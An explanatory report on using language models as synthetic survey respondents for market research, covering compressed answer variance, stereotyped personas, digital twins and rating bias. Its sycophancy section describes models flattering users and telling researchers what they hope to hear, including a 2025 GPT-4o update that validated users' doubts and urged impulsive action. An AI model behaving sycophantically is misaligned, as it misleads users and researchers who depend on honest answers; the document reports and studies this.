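*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports a severe case of synthetic answers varying less than human ones. The study gave GPT-5.4 the demographic details of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey and generated 30 synthetic versions of each person. Across 27 questions on immigration and ethics, the standard deviation of the synthetic answers averaged 24% of the human one. (The paper sometimes calls this variance, but 24% of the standard deviation is only about 6% of the variance.) Asking all the questions together instead of in separate calls made no real difference.

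On eight questions, every synthetic respondent gave the same answer. For instance, they all agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better life, while real Singaporeans were divided. Most of the other seven questions were about things few people defend, such as theft and terrorism, and some of the human spread there may come from careless answers. The synthetic answers came much closer to the human spread on whether homosexuality is justifiable, with about 70% of the human standard deviation.

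With 24% of the human spread, the cleaning firm's 300 personas would produce an interval as narrow as one from about 5,200 real shoppers.

One cause of compression is that personas leave out most of what makes people differ. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between the personas' average answers + average variance among people who share a persona

Suchecki and Florès used 31 facts about each of 14,000 Europeans, including 21 personal values, and these explained only 19% of the variance in people's answers. A model that always gave the correct average answer for each persona would therefore forecast averages very well, but its answers would have only 19% of the variance of real people's answers, or 44% of the standard deviation.

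Compression is sometimes weaker. In the same study, synthetic answers had 87% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% with GPT-5-mini, partly because persona details affected the models' answers far more than the same characteristics affected people's. On some questions, the synthetic answers were still far off. One in five Europeans said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with about one in a thousand synthetic respondents.

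### Seventy per cent A, thirty per cent B

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, appears to be another cause. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time, and when they swapped the percentages it always answered B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

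But GPT-4o could describe the distributions it failed to follow. When Jang and colleagues asked for 20 answers in a single list, or for the probabilities themselves, the results came very close to the target. For each task, the answers came in nearly the same order in every list, so the model was reproducing a pattern and not making 20 separate draws.

Raising the temperature to make the model's choices more random cannot realistically fix this. In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o's internal odds in favour of A were more than a million to one. Bringing them down to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

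To find the source of the problem, Jang and colleagues compared three small open models with their versions from before instruction tuning. The share of answers that would have to change to match the target averaged about 20% before tuning and between 34% and 54% after it. In a fourth model, whose developers had released every stage of its training, the error grew at each stage of tuning. Extra training on code did no harm. The untuned models were hardly reliable either, so instruction tuning seems to worsen an existing weakness.

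The same thing happens with opinions. On survey questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of persona-question pairs. In a panel of 300 such personas, answers can vary only as much as the differences between the personas make them vary.

Newer models vary on the 70/30 test. GPT-5.4 chose the more common answer 77% of the time, close to the expected 70%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time. But GPT-5.4 also kept only 24% of the spread in Singapore, so better random draws are evidently not enough to make a panel as varied as a population.

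### When a language model does the rating

A follow-up rating, in which a model turns a written reply into a number, can also look too precise. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* tested this with 345 short texts that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to express a given rating from 1 to 5. The study compared Claude's ratings of its own texts with those from semantic similarity rating.

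The variance of Claude's rating errors was 0.21, about a quarter of the 0.87 for the similarity method. GPT-4o's errors on Claude's texts had almost the same variance, 0.23, so the low figure is not simply a result of Claude rating its own texts. The study concludes that any rating by a language model will look more precise than it should.

That goes a bit too far, since smaller errors are partly just a sign of better rating. Claude gave exactly the intended number for 73% of the texts, compared with 50% for the similarity method. The trouble is that its errors mostly went the same way. On average, Claude rated the texts 0.23 too low, while the similarity method rated them 0.08 too high. The usual formula gives these results for the average error over all 345 texts:

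| Rating method | Average error | 95% interval | Does the interval include zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 | No |
| Text similarity | +0.08 | −0.02 to +0.18 | Yes |

Claude is more accurate for rating a few texts, as measured by mean squared error calculated from each method's bias and variance. Beyond about 14 texts, the similarity method gives the more accurate average, because its errors are larger but cancel out, unlike Claude's. The crossover point is only a rough estimate. The "correct" rating was the one Claude had been told to express, so some of the errors may come from how Claude wrote the texts rather than how it rated them.

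### What happens to a significance test

A significance test on synthetic data shows only whether the model would produce the difference again, not whether real consumers would show it.

Suppose shoppers like the tablet and the spray equally, but the word "refillable" raises the model's average rating of the tablet by 0.05. The firm tests each product on a separate synthetic panel:

| Respondents per product | Standard deviation of ratings | Difference ÷ standard error | Significant at the 5% level? |
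|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.6 | No |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 300 | 0.24 | 2.6 | Yes |

The firm can therefore make a quirk of the model look like a statistically significant preference by running more personas, which costs little. If the answers are compressed into a narrow range, it doesn't need the extra personas. Lam and colleagues left significance stars out of their comparison of averages because, with 60,360 synthetic answers, nearly every difference would have been significant.

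Compression also distorts effect sizes, which researchers often express in standard deviations. A real difference of 0.1 points is 0.1 standard deviations among shoppers, but about 0.42 on a panel with 24% of their spread. A firm would need nearly 1,600 people per product in its human test for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but would recruit only about 90 if it used the panel's figure to plan the test.

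### Getting the spread back

A defender of synthetic panels can reply that much of this comes from asking badly, and that if a model can describe a distribution of answers, the firm should ask for that instead of collecting single answers.

There is good evidence that asking a model once for a whole population's answers is more accurate than asking many personas. On 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found that 46% of the answers from GPT-4o's personas would have had to change to match the human results, compared with 22% when they asked the model for the population's answers directly. The direct estimates were also more accurate than the personas' answers on the questions where the direct estimates were at their worst.

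For uses that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 46% to 36% at no extra cost. Almost any added variation would improve a panel whose answers are too similar, so they also checked whether the new variation made sense. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas moved closer to the real ones, which would not have happened with random noise. Semantic similarity rating is another way to get a more realistic spread of answers.

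With a realistic spread, the firm can see whether a product divides shoppers, and tiny differences no longer look large in its significance tests. It can also better judge how many real people to recruit. But a realistic spread doesn't show whether the average is right. Gemini's answers in the European study had 87% of the human variance, yet its averages were typically 0.44 standard deviations from people's. GPT-5.4's averages in Singapore were off by about 0.4, with far less spread. The questions and countries differed, so the comparison is rough, but Gemini's wider spread clearly did not make its averages accurate.

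The cleaning firm could get a distribution like the second row here:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 3.1 | 1.14 |
| Model's description | 5% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 3.7 | 1.14 |

The spread is right, and only 20% of the answers would have to change to match the shoppers' answers, slightly better than GPT-4o's result on the Pew questions. If the firm's software drew 10,000 respondents from the second row, it would report an average of about 3.7, give or take 0.02, and the tablet would still wrongly pass the firm's threshold of 3.5.

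## Do synthetic respondents tell the researcher what the researcher hopes to hear?

The tablet passes its test because the model's average is too high. Researchers often blame this kind of error on sycophancy, the tendency to please whoever is asking. In a product test, the person asking has often helped to invent the product. But people use the word "sycophancy" for at least four different tendencies, and a fix for one may not affect the others.

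A model may agree with a hypothesis revealed in the prompt, so the tablet's ratings rise when the wording shows what the team hopes to hear. It may rate products too highly even when the prompt is neutral (over-positivity). In a conversation, it may keep cooperating when a real shopper would have left. It may also give socially desirable answers, which make a person look good, such as claiming to refill every bottle.

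### Training on approval

Training a text predictor to be an assistant commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the responses people prefer more likely.

All four tendencies could come from how models are trained. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. Over-positivity could arise in the same way, since an encouraging reply is more pleasant to read than a rejection. Raters also reward an assistant for moving a task forward, so training contains few examples of someone losing interest and leaving. Developers also train models not to express prejudice, which may make it harder for a model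 to play a prejudiced person.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training as an extra signal, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its admission that the changes weakened the main signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

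RLHF may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Some researchers have found sycophancy in models before RLHF, though another researcher could not replicate this on OpenAI's untuned models. In a comparison of 17 models, alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence is observational and often doesn't show whether sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the algorithm that optimises for it, or the two together.

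A model's sycophancy can also depend on whether a firm uses it through a chat app or through the API, the interface through which software sends prompts. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described personal conflicts from a Reddit forum to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both ways. The apps were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek was the exception in a test that told the same conflict from each side. It cleared both parties of blame in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43% in the app. The study didn't test product ratings, but personas that a team tries out in a chat window may behave differently in a vendor's software, even with the same model.

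### Two ways to ask about a tablet

Suppose the cleaning firm gives the model a persona and then uses one of these prompts:

- **Leading:** "We're excited to launch a tablet that finally ends plastic waste under the sink. Don't you agree it beats buying a new bottle every time? How likely are you to buy it?"
- **Neutral:** "Product A is a tablet that dissolves in a refillable spray bottle. Six tablets cost $12. Product B is a ready-mixed spray that costs $4. Which would you buy, if either?"

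In the leading prompt, "excited" and "finally" show which answer the writer wants, and "Don't you agree" supplies that answer. The neutral prompt doesn't reveal which product the firm is developing, and it presents "neither" as an ordinary answer. A persona can also reveal the hypothesis. If the only attitude it mentions is a worry about plastic waste, the model has little basis for rejecting a product that reduces that waste.

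Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of such wording on five models. The questions concerned legal texts, for example whether a clause was valid. These are GPT-4o's results on 3,394 English questions:

| Wording | Answers equivalent to "valid" |
|---|---|
| Is this clause valid or void? | 63% |
| Is this clause valid? | 37% |
| Do you agree that this clause is valid? | 42% |
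| Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | 47% |

All five models answered "yes" more often to "Don't you agree" than to the plain yes/no question. But none of them leaned towards yes overall. Every yes/no version in the table produced fewer answers equivalent to "valid" than the neutral choice between two options did. Four of the five models, including GPT-4o, also answered "no" more often to "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. People, by contrast, tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

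So a leading question can push a model towards yes even if it starts out biased towards no. Braun used no personas, tested only one wording per condition and ran models that are now old, so the percentages won't carry over to a consumer panel. It's better to avoid yes/no questions where possible. Also asking the question in reversed form can expose the problem.

Simulated interviews carry a further risk, which is that the interviewer's replies can sway the model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that an objection sways a model more when it comes as a conversational follow-up than when the model sees both positions side by side. They also found that casual feedback had more influence than formal criticism. If a persona says "no thanks" and the interviewer replies "but think of all the plastic you'd save", the persona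 may well change its answer, and the firm will learn very little about shoppers from the change.

### Customers who never leave

Ordinary research participants are hard to use for testing whether synthetic customers stay too long, because someone paid to play a person booking a flight will book the flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used customers deciding whether to spend their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service had an AI sales agent talk to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

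Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half with eventual buyers, and stopped each one about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. At each point, a version of Claude playing a parent with the customer's real profile received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Another model call then labelled both this message and the customer's real one as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

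bias = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message

Both messages follow the same history, so the simulated parent can't seem keener just because its conversation became friendlier. If the labelling model scores too high in some contexts, it does so equally for both messages, and the error cancels. Chen also compared the bias for buyers with the bias for non-buyers, which removes the effect of any general habit, such as politeness.

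| | Eventual buyers | Eventual non-buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| Resisting, real → simulated | 16.0% → 13.6% | 25.1% → 13.5% |
| Considering, real → simulated | 33.7% → 46.6% | 21.9% → 40.1% |

The simulator turned refusals into interest. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated reply was "How much?" The simulator did not invent purchases, since the share of non-buyers in the "deciding" stage stayed at 4.3%.

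The bias for buyers was only +0.09 overall because larger errors largely cancelled out. It was +0.20 early on, +0.28 in the middle and −0.20 near the end. For non-buyers, the bias grew from +0.25 to +0.50 as the real parents lost interest. Chen found almost the same overall gap between the groups with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the simulator, and a slightly larger one with DeepSeek as the labelling model.

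Chen concludes that telling the model it may lose interest moved the error instead of removing it. Chen told the model that real parents can be cold, brief or impatient, and that it should not feign interest out of politeness. The bias for non-buyers fell to +0.10, but the bias for buyers went to −0.19, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. The instruction had made all the simulated parents colder, including those whose real counterparts were about to pay.

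That makes the instruction look a little worse than it is, because no simulator could fully pass this test. A customer's next message depends partly on things that aren't in the conversation, such as a spouse's opinion. Suppose ten parents have had identical conversations so far, and five are about to refuse (0) while five are about to consider the offer (3). A perfect simulator would also produce five of each response, but it couldn't reliably match them to the right parents. Its expected average would be 1.5 in both groups, which is too high for the parents who refuse and too low for the others, even though the overall split is correct.

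For many pre-tests, the panel's overall result matters most. About 28% of the service's customers paid, and when Chen's figures are weighted to match, the average bias is about +0.31 without the instruction and +0.02 with it. The instruction worked very well by this measure, but it would still mislead a firm that wanted to know which customers were about to leave. A firm with a new product also can't check its results against real messages, as Chen could, so it can't tell whether it has made its panel too cold.

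The study covers one service in one country, where parents may refuse more indirectly than customers elsewhere. No human checked the model's labels. Chen simulated only single messages, and the errors might grow over a whole conversation.

### Assistant bias

Researchers who build simulated users for testing chatbots call this cooperativeness "assistant bias". Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for it inside a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real chatbot conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and recorded its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They then subtracted the assistant average from the user average to get a "user role vector", the direction the activations shift when the model takes the user's part. This vector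 pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits they measured, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, though the relationships were modest.

Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes makes the model sound more like a user. Its request for help with flat-pack furniture was long and formal without the vector, but began, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" when the vector was added.

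Jeong and colleagues then had the model read 735 real conversations turn by turn and predict when the user would give up. Without the vector, the model predicted that the user would quit in 48% of conversations. With the vector at its strongest setting, that rose to 67%, but the model picked the right turn in only 4.4% of conversations in both cases. GPT-5.4, without the vector, predicted quitting in only 26%. As with Chen's instruction, simulated users left more often but not at the right time. The vector also exaggerated the behaviour described in users' profiles and could override differences between users, which is a serious drawback for anyone building a varied panel.

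In a typical concept test, the persona gives only one rating, so it has no chance to leave. Real shoppers can scroll past the advertisement or may never notice the shelf, while every synthetic shopper reads and considers the whole description. The panel therefore measures interest among attentive shoppers, and the firm shouldn't treat that as a forecast of demand.

Cooperative personas can also make a poor questionnaire look sound. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 qualitative researchers practised interviews on simulated participants and found them useful for spotting gaps, but warned that they could hide weak questions. If the cleaning firm asks, "What role does spray play in your life?", a persona will probably answer with a thoughtful paragraph, even though a real shopper might laugh at the question.

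### Famous brands and respectable opinions

Tigre and Souto give an effect size for over-positivity of d = 1.96, measured in standard deviations, which they attribute to a 2025 conference paper by Carolin Kaiser and colleagues. If human answers follow a bell curve and d uses their standard deviation, the average synthetic answer would be more positive than about 97% of human ones. Tigre and Souto don't explain which answers the figure covers, so it is a poor guide to how overly positive another panel's answers will be.

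Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) report the Nürnberg Institute's brand study in a later article, *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, though they don't give that figure. They surveyed 461 Americans who regularly bought soft drinks and used GPT-4o to simulate each of them from demographic details. The synthetic answers about brands differed from the real ones by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. They overrated famous brands, such as Coca-Cola and Sprite, more than less familiar ones, such as Moxie and Orangina. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, also found that synthetic coffee drinkers overrated well-known brands. A panel with this bias would make it look harder than it is for a new spray to compete with an established one.

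Changing the mix of personas won't correct answers that are too favorable. Tigre and Souto distinguish having the wrong customers in the panel from having the right customers give the wrong answers. If a panel contains too many young city-dwellers, the firm can give each of them less weight. But if the model overstates how much they want the product, their answers are wrong at any weight, and the firm needs human answers to correct them.

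Researchers have studied socially desirable answers more in politics than in shopping. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used three models to simulate 5,441 respondents to a US election survey. For nine questions, they identified the more socially acceptable end of the answers, such as more public spending to help people afford health insurance. All three models' answers were closer to that end than real respondents' answers, by an average of 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. For a question with separate options, a difference of 0.2 means the model chose the acceptable one 20 percentage points more often than people did.

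They then tried methods that reduce the problem in human surveys. The table shows the average distance from the human answers before they tried these methods, ignoring direction, and how much each method changed that distance. Negative changes are improvements.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral, third-person wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
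| Instruction to reason objectively | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Request for honesty, with a promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Using more neutral language and asking what "this respondent" would think reduced the bias in two of the models and seemed to increase it in the third. Promising not to judge increased it in GPT-4.1-mini. That promise works on people by relieving a fear of embarrassment, and there is no obvious reason it should work on a model. Most of these effects are too uncertain to generalise beyond the nine questions, but using the third person alone reduced the bias more reliably in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

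The acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so part of the bias may be political. The cleaning firm should still be careful when testing its tablet on synthetic respondents, because buying less plastic is respectable.

### Models that are too negative

Some evidence points away from flattery. In the Colgate-Palmolive study, synthetic respondents asked directly for a rating clustered at the midpoint, below most people's ratings, and the synthetic panels rated weak concepts lower than people did. Maier and colleagues attribute over-positivity to how researchers collect the answers. That can't be the full explanation, because over-positivity persisted in the soft-drink study even with semantic similarity rating.

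In a broader test, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026, *Plausible but Not Valid*) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a questionnaire about work. Some of its statements favour workplace change and others oppose it. Someone who agrees with both kinds is agreeing out of habit, so averaging the two measures that habit. On average, the models agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations. They ranged from 0.54 below people for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above for Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite, so the choice of model matters more here than the average.

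Across the questionnaire, the models' answers also averaged 0.49 points lower than the employees'. The models used the middle of the scale more and the ends less. The prompt had told them not to give socially desirable answers, which may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the employees were rating their own work, which people tend to do generously.

Human participants may also rate new products too generously in surveys. The Colgate-Palmolive participants' ratings suggest that most of them would have bought most of the products, which is hard to believe. A synthetic panel that averages 3.5 would look too negative compared with those ratings, but it could still greatly overestimate sales.

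### When enthusiasm changes the decision

Like any other bias, over-positivity is harmless to a ranking if it raises every option equally, but not if some options gain more than others. Suppose the cleaning firm can test two of these three products on people:

| Product | Real shoppers | Panel that adds 0.5 to everything | Panel that favours green products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refillable tablet | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
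| Unscented spray | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Bleach gel | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Both panels' ratings are too high by an average of 0.4 to 0.5 points. The first panel still selects the spray and the gel, which shoppers prefer. The second selects the tablet and the spray, so the gel never reaches a real shopper. The firm can't tell the two panels apart by how high their ratings are.

Even equal enthusiasm for every product distorts some tests, and not only those with a fixed pass mark such as 3.5. The scale stops at 5, so if a panel rates everything near the top, its ratings can't show which product is better. When a test includes a "neither" option, enthusiasm raises the appeal of the products but not of "neither", so the test will understate how many people would buy nothing.

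Tests of persuasion are the hardest case, because the option designed to please the customer more may also make the model more agreeable. Chen's conversations show this effect. After the sales agent asked a neutral question, 3.5% of real parents' messages and 4.7% of simulated ones showed them considering the purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. Because the simulator was nearly accurate for questions but about 30 points too high for pitches, a company using it to train sales staff would teach them to pitch too much. If the cleaning firm tests a plain label against one full of promises, its panel could favour the promises for the same reason.

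## Do synthetic respondents answer as individuals or as stereotypes?

A stereotyped answer reflects what people believe is typical of a group and leaves out the differences among its members. Such answers distort a firm's comparisons between groups of customers, whereas enthusiasm that is equal across all personas cancels out.

### An older rural shopper

Suppose one of the cleaning firm's personas is a 71-year-old woman in a rural area, and the firm asks whether she would choose the dissolving tablet or the ready-mixed spray. If the model's training text often portrays older country people as wary of new things, the model is more likely to answer "the spray". Most real women like her may also prefer the spray, but many would choose the tablet, perhaps because the nearest shop is 20 miles away and tablets are easy to store.

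Say that 55% of older rural shoppers prefer the spray, compared with 45% of young urban ones. The two groups are the same size, and the model always gives the likelier answer for each:

| | Older rural shoppers choosing spray | Young urban shoppers choosing spray | Share of all variation that lies between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 55% | 45% | 1% |
| Synthetic panel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

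The gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 100, and everyone within each group gives the same answer. Half of the whole panel still chooses the spray, as half of real shoppers do, so a firm that checked only the overall result would find nothing wrong.

Suchecki and Florès found the same tendency in real models, though it was less extreme. The 31 facts explained only 19% of the variance in Europeans' answers. In the synthetic answers, the same facts produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

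The models relied on a few of the facts in each persona, especially the one closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers hid the most influential fact, the second most influential became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. A single remark about plastic waste could therefore largely determine a persona's answer about a refillable bottle.

### Who likes Broadway?

Consumer tastes show the same problem. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 2012 survey in which 9,249 Americans said which of 17 kinds of music they liked. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all released in 2025, answered as each of these people. The personas gave age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural residence.

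The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely one group was than another to like a kind of music, after accounting for the other traits. The synthetic figures combine the three models.

| Music | Comparison | Real gap | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | Women minus men | +11 | +56 |
| Country | Women minus men | +5 | +1 |
| Bluegrass | White minus non-white | +12 | +50 |
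| Reggae | White minus non-white | −4 | −40 |
| Electronic | White minus non-white | +2 | −14 |
| Pop | White minus non-white | +8 | −17 |

The models exaggerated some differences, nearly erased women's stronger preference for country music, and reversed the racial gap for pop. They also linked classical music and jazz to high incomes, although income was almost unrelated to either in the real survey.

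Ma and colleagues suggest that the internet contains far more talk about culture than records of who likes what, so a model can learn that opera is seen as elite and hip-hop as young, but not how people's tastes actually combine. Their study can't confirm this explanation. If it is right, the cleaning firm's synthetic respondents could also give stereotyped answers, because people have written a lot about who cleans the house.

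Other gaps between groups shrank because nearly all the synthetic respondents gave the same answer. About 96% of GPT-4.1's respondents liked classic rock, compared with 51% of real people.

### Twins built from 500 answers

The obvious remedy for stereotypes is to tell the model more about each person. Peng and colleagues at Columbia University ran the largest public test of this, since published in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on*. In the test, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset took part in 19 new preregistered studies. Each person's digital twin, built from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then answered the same new questions.

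The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article, attitudes to hiring by algorithm and interest in a particular job. The main model was GPT-4.1. For each outcome, the researchers calculated:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between a person's answer and the twin's ÷ length of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether people who scored higher tended to have twins who scored higher.

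| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise these twins as "75% accurate", although random answers were 63% accurate and someone who always answered 4 on a seven-point scale could never score below 50%. If random answers count as 0 and perfect ones as 100, the model scored 28 with no information about the person and 32 with 500 of that person's answers. Using the 500 answers was only slightly more accurate than using 14 demographic traits, and the difference was not statistically significant.

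The 500 answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, though a correlation of 0.20 still means that the twins explained only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. In their example, two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still off by one point, but the twins are in the right order.

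People's earlier answers evidently contained limited information about the new questions, so the model was not the only cause of the weak predictions. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same 500 answers plus other participants' responses to the new question. Even when trained on 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The digital twins did about as well as a statistical model trained on 180 participants, without needing anyone to answer the new question first, which could be useful to a firm with a new product.

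Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on the dataset. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, at temperature zero. Better models than all of these are now available.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the distortions are less firmly established than the accuracy figures.

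One problem with the twins, which are models given a real person's persona, is what the researchers call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from its person's answer, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave without a persona.

The twins were even closer, at 0.132, to personas with only the 14 demographic traits, which is the evidence for stereotyping. Some of this closeness is expected, because the same model wrote both sets of answers and real answers contain noise that no model could predict. The closeness suggests that the 500 answers made little difference once the model knew someone's demographics. It doesn't show that the twins exaggerated differences between groups, as the synthetic music fans did.

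The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern called representation bias. Ma and colleagues found nearly the reverse for music, where the models did slightly worse on richer, better-educated and white respondents. A firm therefore can't assume it knows in advance which customers' answers the model will predict less accurately.

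The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, so twins might understate people's concerns about a spray bottle that reports its owner's cleaning habits to an app.

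Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose the middle option. A firm relies on this effect when it adds an expensive large bottle to make its medium one look reasonable. Testing the large bottle on such twins would wrongly suggest that it makes no difference.

The twins looked better in famous experiments. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had learned the classic result from its training text.

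### Opinions that fit together too neatly

A stereotype also links opinions to one another. A synthetic shopper who recycles may also buy organic food, distrust bleach and pay extra for refills, while many real shoppers do only one or two of these things.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with people on 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. They measured constraint, or how closely a person's opinions go together. It was substantially higher among the synthetic respondents, and demographic traits accounted for much more of it. The models overemphasised the main division of opinion and missed smaller ones.

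Suchecki and Florès similarly found that Europeans' answers to 15 questions varied in the equivalent of nearly ten independent ways, compared with about five for the synthetic answers.

In music, the models got links between tastes wrong, but the links were no stronger on average than people's, so a firm could not correct such a panel by weakening every link. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average link between liking two kinds of music was 0.26 for people and 0.25 for the models. But liking hip-hop and liking bluegrass were almost unrelated among people (0.07) and strongly related among synthetic respondents (0.61).

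These errors leave some real customers without a synthetic counterpart. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest synthetic one. Near the top of the range of these distances, where people are hardest to match, the nearest synthetic person was 20% to 37% farther away than the nearest other real person. Some models produced mainly typical people, while others produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's.

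For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko created imaginary respondents by randomly drawing each answer separately from the real percentages for that question. In the main tests, these respondents came closer to real people than any of the six models did. This is a poor result for the models, even though the imaginary respondents had the advantage of using the human data. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some other settings narrowed or closed this gap, but none matched a statistical model that also used the real links between questions.

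### The name of a country

A firm that sells abroad might give each persona a nationality. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested the effect of this on answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When personas had only a gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between a model's country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone gave the same result, and a profile with 20 facts did no better.

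Within each country, the synthetic answers barely predicted individuals' real answers. The typical correlation was 0.03 or less, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model that used five demographic facts. So the firm could create 685 varied synthetic Italians, as the study did, and still get answers that reflect little more than the language model's general picture of Italy.

Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as well as the model did and estimated their actual levels much more accurately. The study used two small, older models, so larger ones may contain more information about each country. The study also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions, mostly because the prompt didn't specify which end of a numbered scale meant "agree". Labelling both ends largely fixed this.

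### Groups that outsiders write about

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why stereotypes harm some people more than others. Online text rarely states its author's race, gender or disability. When a text mentions "a blind person", a sighted person may well have written it. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore imitate what sighted people say about blind people.

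To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. They compared both sets with answers from four models, including GPT-4, in the summer of 2023. When asked what life is like in America, models playing a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people.

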